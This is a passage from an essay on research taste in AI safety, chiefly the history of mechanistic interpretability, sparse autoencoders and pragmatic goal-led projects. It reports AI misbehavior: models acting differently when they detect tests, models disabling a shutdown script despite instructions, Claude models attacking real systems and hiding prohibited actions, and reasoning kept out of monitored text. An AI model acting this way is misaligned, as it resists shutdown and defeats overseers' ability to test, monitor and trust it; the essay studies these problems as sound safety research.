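By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied between problems. The model refused to attempt one of the eight problems. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including computing time, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

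Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict an experiment's score from its description and the earlier results from the same run. The simplest guess is that the score will equal the previous one. The best models' error was about halfway between the error of that guess and the smallest error that random variation allows.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no truly new component in any model or human submission, so the problems may not have required one.

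All eight problems had a clear, fast and reliable score, which safety research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a version of four of the problems that hid the scoring rule. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although four problems are too few for this result to be statistically reliable. A model that chooses experiments well when it knows the scoring rule may therefore do worse on questions without a clear score, such as whether an AI system is hiding its goals.

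### Choosing the question

*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to work on it. TasteVal measures only tactical taste because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, and they note that their results don't cover picking problems worth solving. Another recent test, described in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), has the same limit. Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing time to do open-ended research, but took the central questions from two unpublished papers by human researchers.

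A person can be good at one kind of taste and bad at the other. Garriga-Alonso, for example, mastered the techniques of Bayesian machine learning before deciding that the field was a poor choice. Feedback probably explains much of the difference. Someone who runs an experiment a day can make hundreds of tactical choices a year and soon find out how they went. The same person may choose a field two or three times in a career, and learn only years later whether they chose well. AI developers have a similar difficulty, since they can easily reward a model for a better score but can't wait twenty years to see whether it chose a better research question.

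None of these studies scored forecasts of which safety agendas would succeed. TASTE comes closest, but it compares researchers' opinions with those of other researchers. Forecasts of an agenda's success would be hard to score even years later. If somebody had predicted in 2020 that Olah's agenda would greatly help alignment, Ngo would now call the forecast correct and Habryka would call it wrong.

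The links in a theory of impact are easier to score. In the project on evaluation awareness, for example, a researcher could predict an 80% chance that subtracting the direction will leave the model's performance on ordinary tasks almost unchanged, and find out within weeks. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 80% forecast would score 0.04 if performance stayed almost unchanged and 0.64 if it didn't. After a few dozen forecasts, a team would have some idea how far to trust its judgment.

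A chain of likely links can still be unlikely as a whole. If each of the five links in that project has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has only a 33% chance of holding.

Researchers could score strategic taste too by rating questions before anyone works on them and checking later whether people in neighboring areas used the answers. That would take years, and they could never check their ratings of questions that nobody pursued.

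## What curiosity-led interpretability has produced

Many AI safety researchers have spent years studying how neural networks compute their answers, a question they chose largely by taste. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the field grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years.

The researchers also had practical hopes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* mentions finding the circuits behind dishonesty or bias and redesigning them. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They thought it might help people anticipate safety problems in models that didn't exist yet. These hopes formed a loose theory of impact that gave little help in choosing between projects.

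### Reading an image network

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied InceptionV1, a network that Google had trained to recognize objects in photographs. They generated images that made a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible, looked at photographs that had the same effect, and examined the strengths of the connections between neurons. Many neurons responded to recognizable features, such as curves at a certain angle or the heads of dogs. In one circuit, a neuron for cars received input from neurons for windows, wheels and car bodies, and its connections made it respond more strongly when windows were at the top and wheels at the bottom.

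The work was appealing because the parts looked designed, although nobody had designed them. Olah's team suspected that similar parts would turn up in many networks, which would let researchers build up a shared anatomy of neural networks. The evidence at this stage came mostly from careful observation. In the most demanding test, in 2021, the team followed its own explanation to set the connections of an artificial curve detector by hand, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones.

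The later layers were much harder to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense, and one well-known neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*.

### Five features in two numbers

The team's leading explanation was superposition. Olah and Cammarata had found a circuit in which a car neuron fed neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. They took this to mean that the network had too few neurons and was storing "car" across neurons that mostly detected other things, so that later neurons could recover it.

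*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed how such storage could work. Two numbers define a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions. But it can hold five features if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. A feature's reading is how far the activity extends along its direction. When one feature is active at strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbors read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes the false signals.

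The trick fails if two features that aren't neighbors are active together. Each then reads only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active together. When Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data with this property, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, sometimes arranged in a pentagon.

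Superposition accounted for neurons that respond to several unrelated features with one principle, and its geometry was elegant. It gave researchers a reason to stop studying neurons directly and turned their task into one mathematicians already knew how to attack, recovering a few active signals from an overlapping mixture. But the experiments showed only that superposition could happen in tiny networks, not that it explained the neurons in InceptionV1.

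### How researchers scored sparse autoencoders

From 2023, most of the effort to undo the overlap went into sparse autoencoders. Training a basic SAE means minimizing this quantity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the model's activity at one moment, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, fᵢ is how strongly the SAE's part i is active, and λ sets the penalty for activity. A good score requires an accurate reconstruction from few active parts. The formula doesn't measure whether those parts are the features the model uses, because nobody has a list of those features.

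The early results were impressive. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had a person rate how well explanations fitted the neurons and sparse autoencoder features of a small one-layer language model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation.

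The formula also made it easy for researchers to compete at reducing reconstruction error for a given level of sparsity. The DeepMind team did this and found SAE designs that performed better, but it could not tell how much error would be acceptable. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team worked on SAEs to find out whether they could make any activity interpretable, but learned little about this in the first six months.

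Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that the usual scores seriously understated how much SAEs damage a model's performance. A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0. Its loss rises to 12.0 if researchers delete the activity at one layer, but only to 2.5 if they replace that activity with an SAE's reconstruction. By a common measure, the SAE has recovered 95% of the loss. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs usually left a model no better than one trained with a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, agreed that the common measure gave misleadingly large numbers.

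### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a different kind of test. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already let researchers do something new. So they tried using SAEs to detect harmful requests from the internal activity of Gemma 2, a language model with nine billion parameters.

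Many of the requests included jailbreaks, text that tricks a model into answering what it would normally refuse. The team trained its detectors on about 4,000 prompts using four jailbreaks, and tested them on about 3,900 prompts from other sources using two new jailbreaks. The test also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. Researchers call this an *out-of-distribution* test because the test data differ in kind from the training data.

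The team expected SAEs to have an edge. A detector built from a few meaningful features should have little room to learn coincidences in the training data, whereas an ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activity. The results went the other way:

- The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks.
- A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training prompts.
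- A detector with about 20 SAE features did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones.
- Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe also did worse when the team trained it on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity, so the reconstruction had apparently lost relevant information. Smith and his colleagues couldn't tell why. The model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the probe was combining many, or the feature may exist and the SAE failed to learn it.

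The team wouldn't have changed course over this result alone. But other groups had found that SAEs did poorly at steering and at *unlearning* (removing dangerous knowledge from a model). Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods matched SAEs even on tasks where SAEs had first looked promising. In their informal account, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that good early results disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong rival method. They admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win." They also warn that newer SAEs scored better on reconstruction without a matching improvement on the tasks.

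These results led the DeepMind team to stop prioritizing SAEs. Smith and colleagues argued that the field's large investment in SAEs had made sense mainly while people hoped they would transform everything else, which now looked unlikely. They thought some of the flaws might still be fixable.

### What SAEs are still good for

SAEs have proved most useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. In the DeepMind experiment, researchers used them to find that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in trivial ways, such as ending in a bracket, which a detector could exploit. The team fixed the data before comparing the methods, so the linear probe also benefited from what they had found with the SAE. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists other findings: models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, they sometimes plan ahead without saying so, and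 one model had a hidden goal that researchers had planted for others to uncover. The last success is less impressive than it first seemed, because searching the training data by meaning also worked well.

Later evidence on whether SAEs find a model's true features is less favorable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from 2026, describes a test on artificial data whose true features were known because the researchers had chosen them. Three of four leading SAE designs found only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Researchers could therefore have spent years improving the reconstruction score without getting much closer to the features they wanted.

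### Gao's case for full understanding

Some researchers concluded that interpretability should pursue less ambitious goals. Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. Gao disagreed in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

Gao compares full understanding to a debugger. A programmer without one adds lines that print a few values, reruns the program and learns a little each time, often while holding a false assumption. A debugger shows the program's actual state and can expose several false assumptions at once. Seeing the actual state matters most when different explanations predict the same behavior, as when a model could be either well-behaved or hiding its aims until it can act on them.

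He also wants knowledge that will still be useful after current models are replaced. Future AI systems will probably be very different, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons may fail on them without warning. Researchers who know why a method works have a better chance of predicting which changes will break it.

Gao accepts that a field needs feedback and proposes ways to get it. Researchers can replace a model's real activity with the activity their written explanations predict and check whether the model still performs well. They can also disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behavior remains. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to progress to stricter ones.

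As evidence of progress, he compares circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to." Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between words, with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 in total. The explanation left out the neurons. Gao's team now explains behavior of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and its circuits pass a somewhat stricter test.

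However, the team gets these circuits from models it trains from scratch with most of the connections forced to zero. Gao guesses that the techniques could extend to existing models. Even in the sparse models, a randomly chosen neuron is much harder to interpret than one in the circuits. His nearer-term goal is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which might teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

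### The objection that nobody can understand it all

One commenter on Gao's essay called full understanding unattainable. If full understanding means that a person can answer any question about a model, that person would have to hold all the detail the model has absorbed about the world, which is too much. Having plenty of time for each question doesn't solve this, because a reliable answer also requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it.

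Gao could aim only for answers that are much better supported than those from simpler methods. The commenter replies that this is hard too, because when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't reveal what the disabled part normally does. The commenter also sees no reason to call the work ambitious if it aims only for better answers. The commenter objects mainly to the stated goal, but likes most of the projects and thinks many are more likely than pragmatic work to apply to future models.

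Another commenter defended the ambitious work by arguing that if developers use a detector to guide a model's training, they give the model an incentive to hide whatever the detector is meant to find. A deeper understanding of the model may be harder to evade and would show developers what to fix. This commenter considers an approach promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labor, and thinks there may be enough time. Gao's projects meet that standard more easily than they would meet a two-year deadline.

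### Cammarata's second look

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on October 15, 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argued that he and much of the field had misread the original evidence. After re-examining the neurons, he concluded that the tangles in InceptionV1 came mostly from ordinary flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools.

He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He rates 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new network's last layer as easily interpretable, whereas researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in that layer of the original.

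Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This contradicted the prediction that small networks would mix unrelated concepts in the same neuron the most, because they have the fewest neurons.

Cammarata also reinterprets the classic examples. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. In the case of the car feature that seemed to spread into dog neurons, he now says that no later neuron reads the combination, so the network wasn't storing anything there. It was the only such circuit he and Olah ever showed, and he knows of no other published example.

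He thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from neurons that gradually expand what they detect. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy," grew to detect "diy," and eventually detected "do it yourself," which contains neither string. Someone who saw only the final neuron would think the things it detects were unrelated.

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign separately as a *pole*. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

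The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 project used weaker tools and a different standard on an older model. Cammarata says the 90% depends on how many weak responses one includes and on what counts as a single job. He added a number largely because early readers felt lost without one.

### Tests of the neuron claims

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on November 10. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Qwen model that is divided into groups of neurons called "experts," only a few of which are chosen to process any piece of text. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, which another model could use to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. That test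 was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text.

In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons really are polysemantic, a milder conclusion than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. For example, one neuron fires on text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or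 less.

| Source | What it examined | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer language model | Human rating out of 14 | Median neuron 0 |
| OpenAI project, 2023 | Older language model | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| Cammarata | Modified InceptionV1, last layer | Neurons easily interpretable | 99–100% |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | About 90% |
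| Shone and Dunlap | Open language models | Cases with two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or less |

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons could steer models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples. SAEs similarly help with discovery but do worse than a trained probe when the target is known. Neurons take less compute to use than SAEs, though, because they don't require training a second network.

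Most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested in the same study seemed to hide dangerous knowledge without removing it. Some of the methods that had beaten SAEs at unlearning in older work may therefore have done so only on the test.

An outside group, inneratom-ai (2026), then studied how the number of important neurons changes with a model's size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token.

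This puts numbers on the objection to Gao. If 3% of the neurons in the largest Gemma model resist explanation, in line with Cammarata's estimate for Qwen, about 8,600 unexplained neurons would be involved in every token, and anything the developers fear could be among them. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% claim itself but has not yet published the result.

### What the critics said

Some readers were enthusiastic about the essay, and one called it a major moment in the history of science. Several interpretability researchers were less impressed, and *Media Monitor* gives replies from three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's computation, and thought the essay would mislead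 the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) calls interpretability one of his favorite fields and says he wants it to stay creative and chaotic. But he also writes that he has no success story to point to in AI safety.

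Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Cammarata's figure is about whether a person can say what a single neuron does, and Hilton's is about how much of the whole computation anyone understands. Someone could know what every part in a car factory is for and still not know why one car in a thousand has faulty brakes. Cammarata accepts part of this criticism, and has said that some readers took his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

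His argument also allows for superposition outside the neurons. In Qwen3-32B, about 1.6 million neurons add their outputs to a shared channel of 5,120 numbers. That channel can hold at most 5,120 perpendicular directions, so the outputs must overlap even if every neuron has one clear function. The SAEs in DeepMind's test worked on a channel of this kind, so neurons with clear functions would not by themselves explain why those SAEs failed.

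Commercial interests also deserve some weight. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The studies from Anthropic and inneratom-ai are therefore valuable as checks from outside Goodfire.

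### Whether taste misled the field

If Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, taste misled researchers for about six years. They accepted superposition, an elegant explanation, based on one circuit, when they could have looked for another or checked whether any later neuron used the first circuit's output. Like the theory of vortex atoms, superposition was hard to refute, because almost any neuron that nobody could interpret seemed to support it.

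Taste also helped correct the mistake. Cammarata spent months on individual neurons, many of them in an image network from 2014. That project would probably have been hard to justify under a strict theory of impact. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that studying toy models or tiny language models requires an especially convincing safety goal, since their quirks may not carry over to the best systems. The same standard would presumably apply to an old image network.

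But practical tests had exposed the weakness of SAEs 19 months earlier. DeepMind's team discovered that a linear probe worked better, and didn't need to know whether networks were tangled to do so. The test couldn't show what had gone wrong, but Cammarata's work offers a partial explanation. The SAE years look more like a failure of measurement than of curiosity, because the researchers were pursuing the wrong numerical target. Olah's habit of inspecting features by eye was no safeguard either, since it had produced the misreading of the car circuit.

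Nobody knows what the field would have achieved if it had stayed with neurons. The tools of 2020 might have been too weak, since Goodfire's researchers relied on AI agents to describe large numbers of neurons. It is also too early to say whether the correction is right. Nobody outside Goodfire has yet published a direct test of the 90% estimate, and testingthewaters points out that the techniques may not apply to commercial models whose designs are secret.

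### Hendrycks's charge

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the field's persistence to a "genius worship culture" in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He urged the community to reflect on this culture and named Olah as the researcher whom people admired too much. He thought the disappointing outcome had been entirely foreseeable, and he had already left interpretability out of a list of open problems in AI safety that he helped write in 2021.

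He and Laura Hiscott had made the longer case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They say the field attracts people with "neat aesthetic tastes" and argue that its funding should depend on its track record, not on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Their list of disappointments goes back a decade. In 2021, for example, researchers found a neat pattern in what activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of sentences. In 2023 DeepMind spent months tracing one skill in a large model, but the resulting explanation worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

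They also argue that the goal makes little sense, because a leading model takes up terabytes and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They would rather study patterns across many neurons at once, as meteorologists study weather without tracking molecules. Anthropic used a method closer to this approach than to circuit tracing when it subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

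Some of the evidence fits the charge. DeepMind's own team thought the field had invested too much in SAEs, and one unreplicated circuit persuaded many people. But deference can't explain why Cammarata believed in the circuit, since he had helped to find it and had seen all the evidence. Deference also didn't stop admirers of Olah's work from publishing unfavorable results about SAEs. A simpler explanation for part of the crowding is that SAE research was easy to start and had a score that newcomers could improve within months. Hendrycks also has a stake in the dispute, since he helped develop the rival approach, and critics choose their examples as selectively as admirers do.

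The reception of Cammarata's essay suggests that the problem Hendrycks describes, if it is real, persists. Within days, readers were calling the essay the most important AI paper of the year, although the evidence on language models consisted of preliminary audits and the technical paper would not appear for more than three weeks. Much of the essay's authority came from its author being one of the field's founders.

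## Why interpretability teams turned to explicit safety goals

Interpretability researchers argued about theories of impact well before sparse autoencoders disappointed them. In 2022 Neel Nanda published a list of about twenty ways interpretability might make AI safer. They ranged from direct ones, such as examining a model for signs of deception before its release, to indirect ones, such as giving regulators a standard they could hold companies to. Researchers could use the list to answer anyone who doubted that the field had a purpose, but it was little help in choosing an experiment, because almost any finding about a network would contribute to one of the twenty.

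The following year Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, went through the list and rejected nearly all of it. He argued that the field was far from being able to audit a model for deception, and that simpler kinds of safety work would achieve many of the same goals sooner. He also thought too many newcomers were going into interpretability. He judged the field by what it could already do, which is a hard test for any young science. But he also asked of each item whether another approach would work better, a question left open in the list.

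For some time, Anthropic's main hope was still to understand AI systems fully. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that people might understand how AI systems work internally before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful. Since then, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved most of their effort to nearer goals.

### From a theory of impact to an experiment

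The DeepMind team announced its method in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A focused project goes through four steps.

1. The researchers write down a theory of impact for how the project could help the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well.
2. From it they pick a North Star, a problem whose solution would leave people better prepared.
3. They turn the North Star into a proxy task that gives a clear result.
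4. They attack the proxy task with the simplest method that might work.

Nanda describes the first two steps as a series of filters. The team starts with everything that might help, then narrows it to problems that somebody has to solve, that suit interpretability researchers better than other people, and that researchers can study on existing models. The team thinks interpretability researchers' main advantages are knowing how to work with a model's internal activity and having a lot of practice at finding out why a model did something when several explanations fit.

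As a check on the third step, researchers should ask whether success on the proxy task would convince them that they had made progress toward the North Star. By this standard, lowering an SAE's reconstruction error was a bad proxy task, because the team couldn't name a North Star that it served.

The fourth step partly guards against the team's own taste. The members noticed that they and other interpretability researchers prefer fancy, intellectually satisfying techniques, which often leads to poor decisions. They now start with the methods that take the least effort: changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering, training a probe, or writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. They want people to invent a new method only after the standard ones have failed on a task that matters.

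The team also runs exploratory projects, in which researchers follow their curiosity when choosing each experiment. These projects begin in a setting that looks useful from several points of view, such as the transcripts of Gemini 3's reinforcement learning training, where the team found a lot of odd behavior. Each project has a time limit, and at the end the researchers must find a proxy task on which their discovery makes a difference. They may choose that task to fit what they found.

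The team illustrates its approach with two cases that fit the four steps like this.

| Step | Awareness of tests | Resistance to shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of impact | Developers need tests they can trust before they release a model | Developers need to know whether alarming behavior is a real warning |
| North Star | Make models act as if nobody were testing them | Tell real misalignment from a harmless mix-up |
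| Proxy task | Restore the alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro disables a shutdown script |
| Simplest method that worked | Subtract one direction | Read the reasoning and change the prompt |

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its tests

The first case is the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 against awareness of tests. Researchers recorded the model's activity on a prompt telling it that it was in a test and on another telling it that it was talking to a real user. Subtracting the second from the first gives a direction v. While the model ran the alignment tests, they replaced its activity x with

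x − αv

where α sets how hard they push. This is the change that raised the measured rate of misaligned behavior from 0% to about 8%.

Nanda concludes that the long effort to reverse-engineer networks contributed essentially nothing to this result, which came from a difference between two prompts. He adds that the work became possible only recently, because earlier models weren't good enough at recognizing tests for anyone to study the problem.

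The 8% is an unreliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because leftover awareness would make it too low and side effects of the steering would make it too high. Testers can estimate the side effects by subtracting random directions of the same size and measuring how much misbehavior appears. But the exact rate mattered less for the decision than learning that 0% was wrong.

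### Gemini and the shutdown script

In the second case, a model works in a computer terminal on a series of math problems and runs a command to get each new one. A message warns that if the model asks for the next problem, the machine will shut down before the model has finished them all. The model can find the shutdown script and sometimes disables it. Some models did this even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

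When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told both to finish some problems and to allow a shutdown, it sometimes put the problems first. Its written reasoning suggested that it did this because it couldn't follow both instructions, although the behavior looks like an AI protecting itself. The DeepMind team started with that reasoning partly because methods that examine a large model's internal activity are resource-intensive. To test the explanation, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that the shutdown took absolute precedence, and Gemini then complied every time.

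This is a good test because the two explanations predict different results. The new sentence would clear up a model's confusion about priorities, but it wouldn't remove a wish to keep running. Full compliance is therefore strong evidence against such a wish, at least in this setting. It isn't conclusive, since a model that recognized the experiment might have complied for that reason. The result also leaves a practical worry, because people will often give real systems conflicting instructions without noticing.

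The team found the answer without looking inside the network. Its members say their work is now broader than classic interpretability, and that they don't much mind what people call it.

### Lindsey's freer approach

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, doesn't follow the order that DeepMind's method prescribes. Its members explore freely first and save practical tasks for a final check. To learn what a chatbot's "assistant" personality consists of, for example, they try features, probes, steering and prompts in whatever order seems promising. They can often use the resulting insight to improve performance on a practical task. Lindsey is wary of introducing the task much earlier because, in his experience, the free exploration produces the insight.

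Suppose both teams wanted to know why a model flatters its users. A DeepMind researcher running a focused project would choose a score, perhaps how often the model agrees with false statements, and judge each idea by how far it lowered it. A researcher on Lindsey's team might notice that the flattery grows stronger when the user seems upset, follow that for some weeks, and measure the effect on false agreement only at the end. The DeepMind researcher would discard useless ideas faster, but the researcher on Lindsey's team would be more likely to discover that flattery was a side effect of something else, such as an attempt to comfort people.

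The best-known success of goal-led interpretability came from a team that follows its curiosity after choosing a problem and until the final check. This case supports working on a real safety problem, trying simple methods, and testing the result on something practical, but it doesn't support using a proxy task to steer every experiment.

### Anthropic's new priorities

On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced a change of direction for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly pursued ambitious interpretability for most of its history, but over the past year it had moved to research that it expected to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of detail.

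Lindsey's reasons come largely from what models now do. One is that people may be losing the simplest way to monitor models, which is to read their answers and written reasoning. This works only if the important reasoning is written down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *White-box* monitoring, which inspects a model's internal activity directly, would cover some of the reasoning that isn't written down, but it is not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

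DeepMind's researchers solved the shutdown case with little effort because Gemini wrote down that two of its instructions conflicted. If a later model resolved the same conflict without writing it down, they would have to look for it in the model's internal activity.

Lindsey also points to a growing need for investigations. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions their instructions prohibited. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported in July 2026 that Claude models had got into real systems in three cases during security tests, because a test environment was set up incorrectly. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 in the institute's own tests. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to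 the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Investigators have to find out what a model was responding to when it acted, and then explain it to people outside the company.

Nanda had predicted this need. In a December 2025 talk about DeepMind's change of direction, he imagined developers catching a model that had planted a security flaw in monitoring code. He argued that nobody would respond properly unless someone could make a rigorous case for what had happened and why. Within a year, Anthropic was devoting much of its interpretability effort to investigations of roughly this kind. This is only one forecast, and people in the field had worried about such incidents for years, but it shows that a theory of impact can correctly predict research needs a year ahead.

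Lindsey keeps two areas of basic science: how models think, and how they *generalize*, meaning how training on some situations affects behavior in others. There is now a safety reason to study both. Developers want to predict how a change in training will affect a model's alignment, and Anthropic argued after the summer's incidents that lasting progress requires understanding how misalignment arises. So the team has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main project, but it still does research when no one can predict how soon it will bring benefits.

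### Goodhart's law

A team that works toward a proxy task can end up optimizing for the proxy instead of the goal behind it. Even a careful team can face a mild version of this problem. Suppose a team tries ten monitoring methods on one benchmark, and each method's score is the sum of its real usefulness and its luck with the benchmark's quirks. Suppose also that usefulness and luck are independent and normally distributed across methods, with the same standard deviation. If that standard deviation is one unit, the winning method will score about 2.2 units above average, but on average only half of that lead will come from real usefulness. With a hundred methods, the winner will score about 3.5 units above average, and again only half of the lead will be real.

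In this version, optimizing for the benchmark still helps, but the team overestimates its success. The problem is worse when people can design a method around the benchmark's quirks. The luck term then grows without limit while the method becomes no more useful, as with the lie detector that catches only announced lies.

DeepMind's team concedes the danger and tells researchers to attack their own results, for example by trying a method on a different kind of data. It also treats a mismatch between the proxy task and the North Star as a reason to replace the task. That advice is sound, but it works only if someone notices the mismatch. Anthropic noticed one with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because a rate of 0% was suspiciously good. If the model's awareness of tests had lowered the rate from 8% to 5%, the company might have taken the change for ordinary progress.

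Abandoning proxy tasks wouldn't remove the problem, though. Researchers who judge by eye are also using a measure, whether a result looks meaningful, and work on superposition did very well on that measure for about six years.

### Whether metrics crowd out understanding

Yogesh makes a different objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. He describes two scoreboards, one for whether researchers have learned something true about how a model works and one for whether a method improved a chosen number, such as the rate of deception. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to use both, but Yogesh expects the second to displace the first because a better number is easier to show to other people than an insight.

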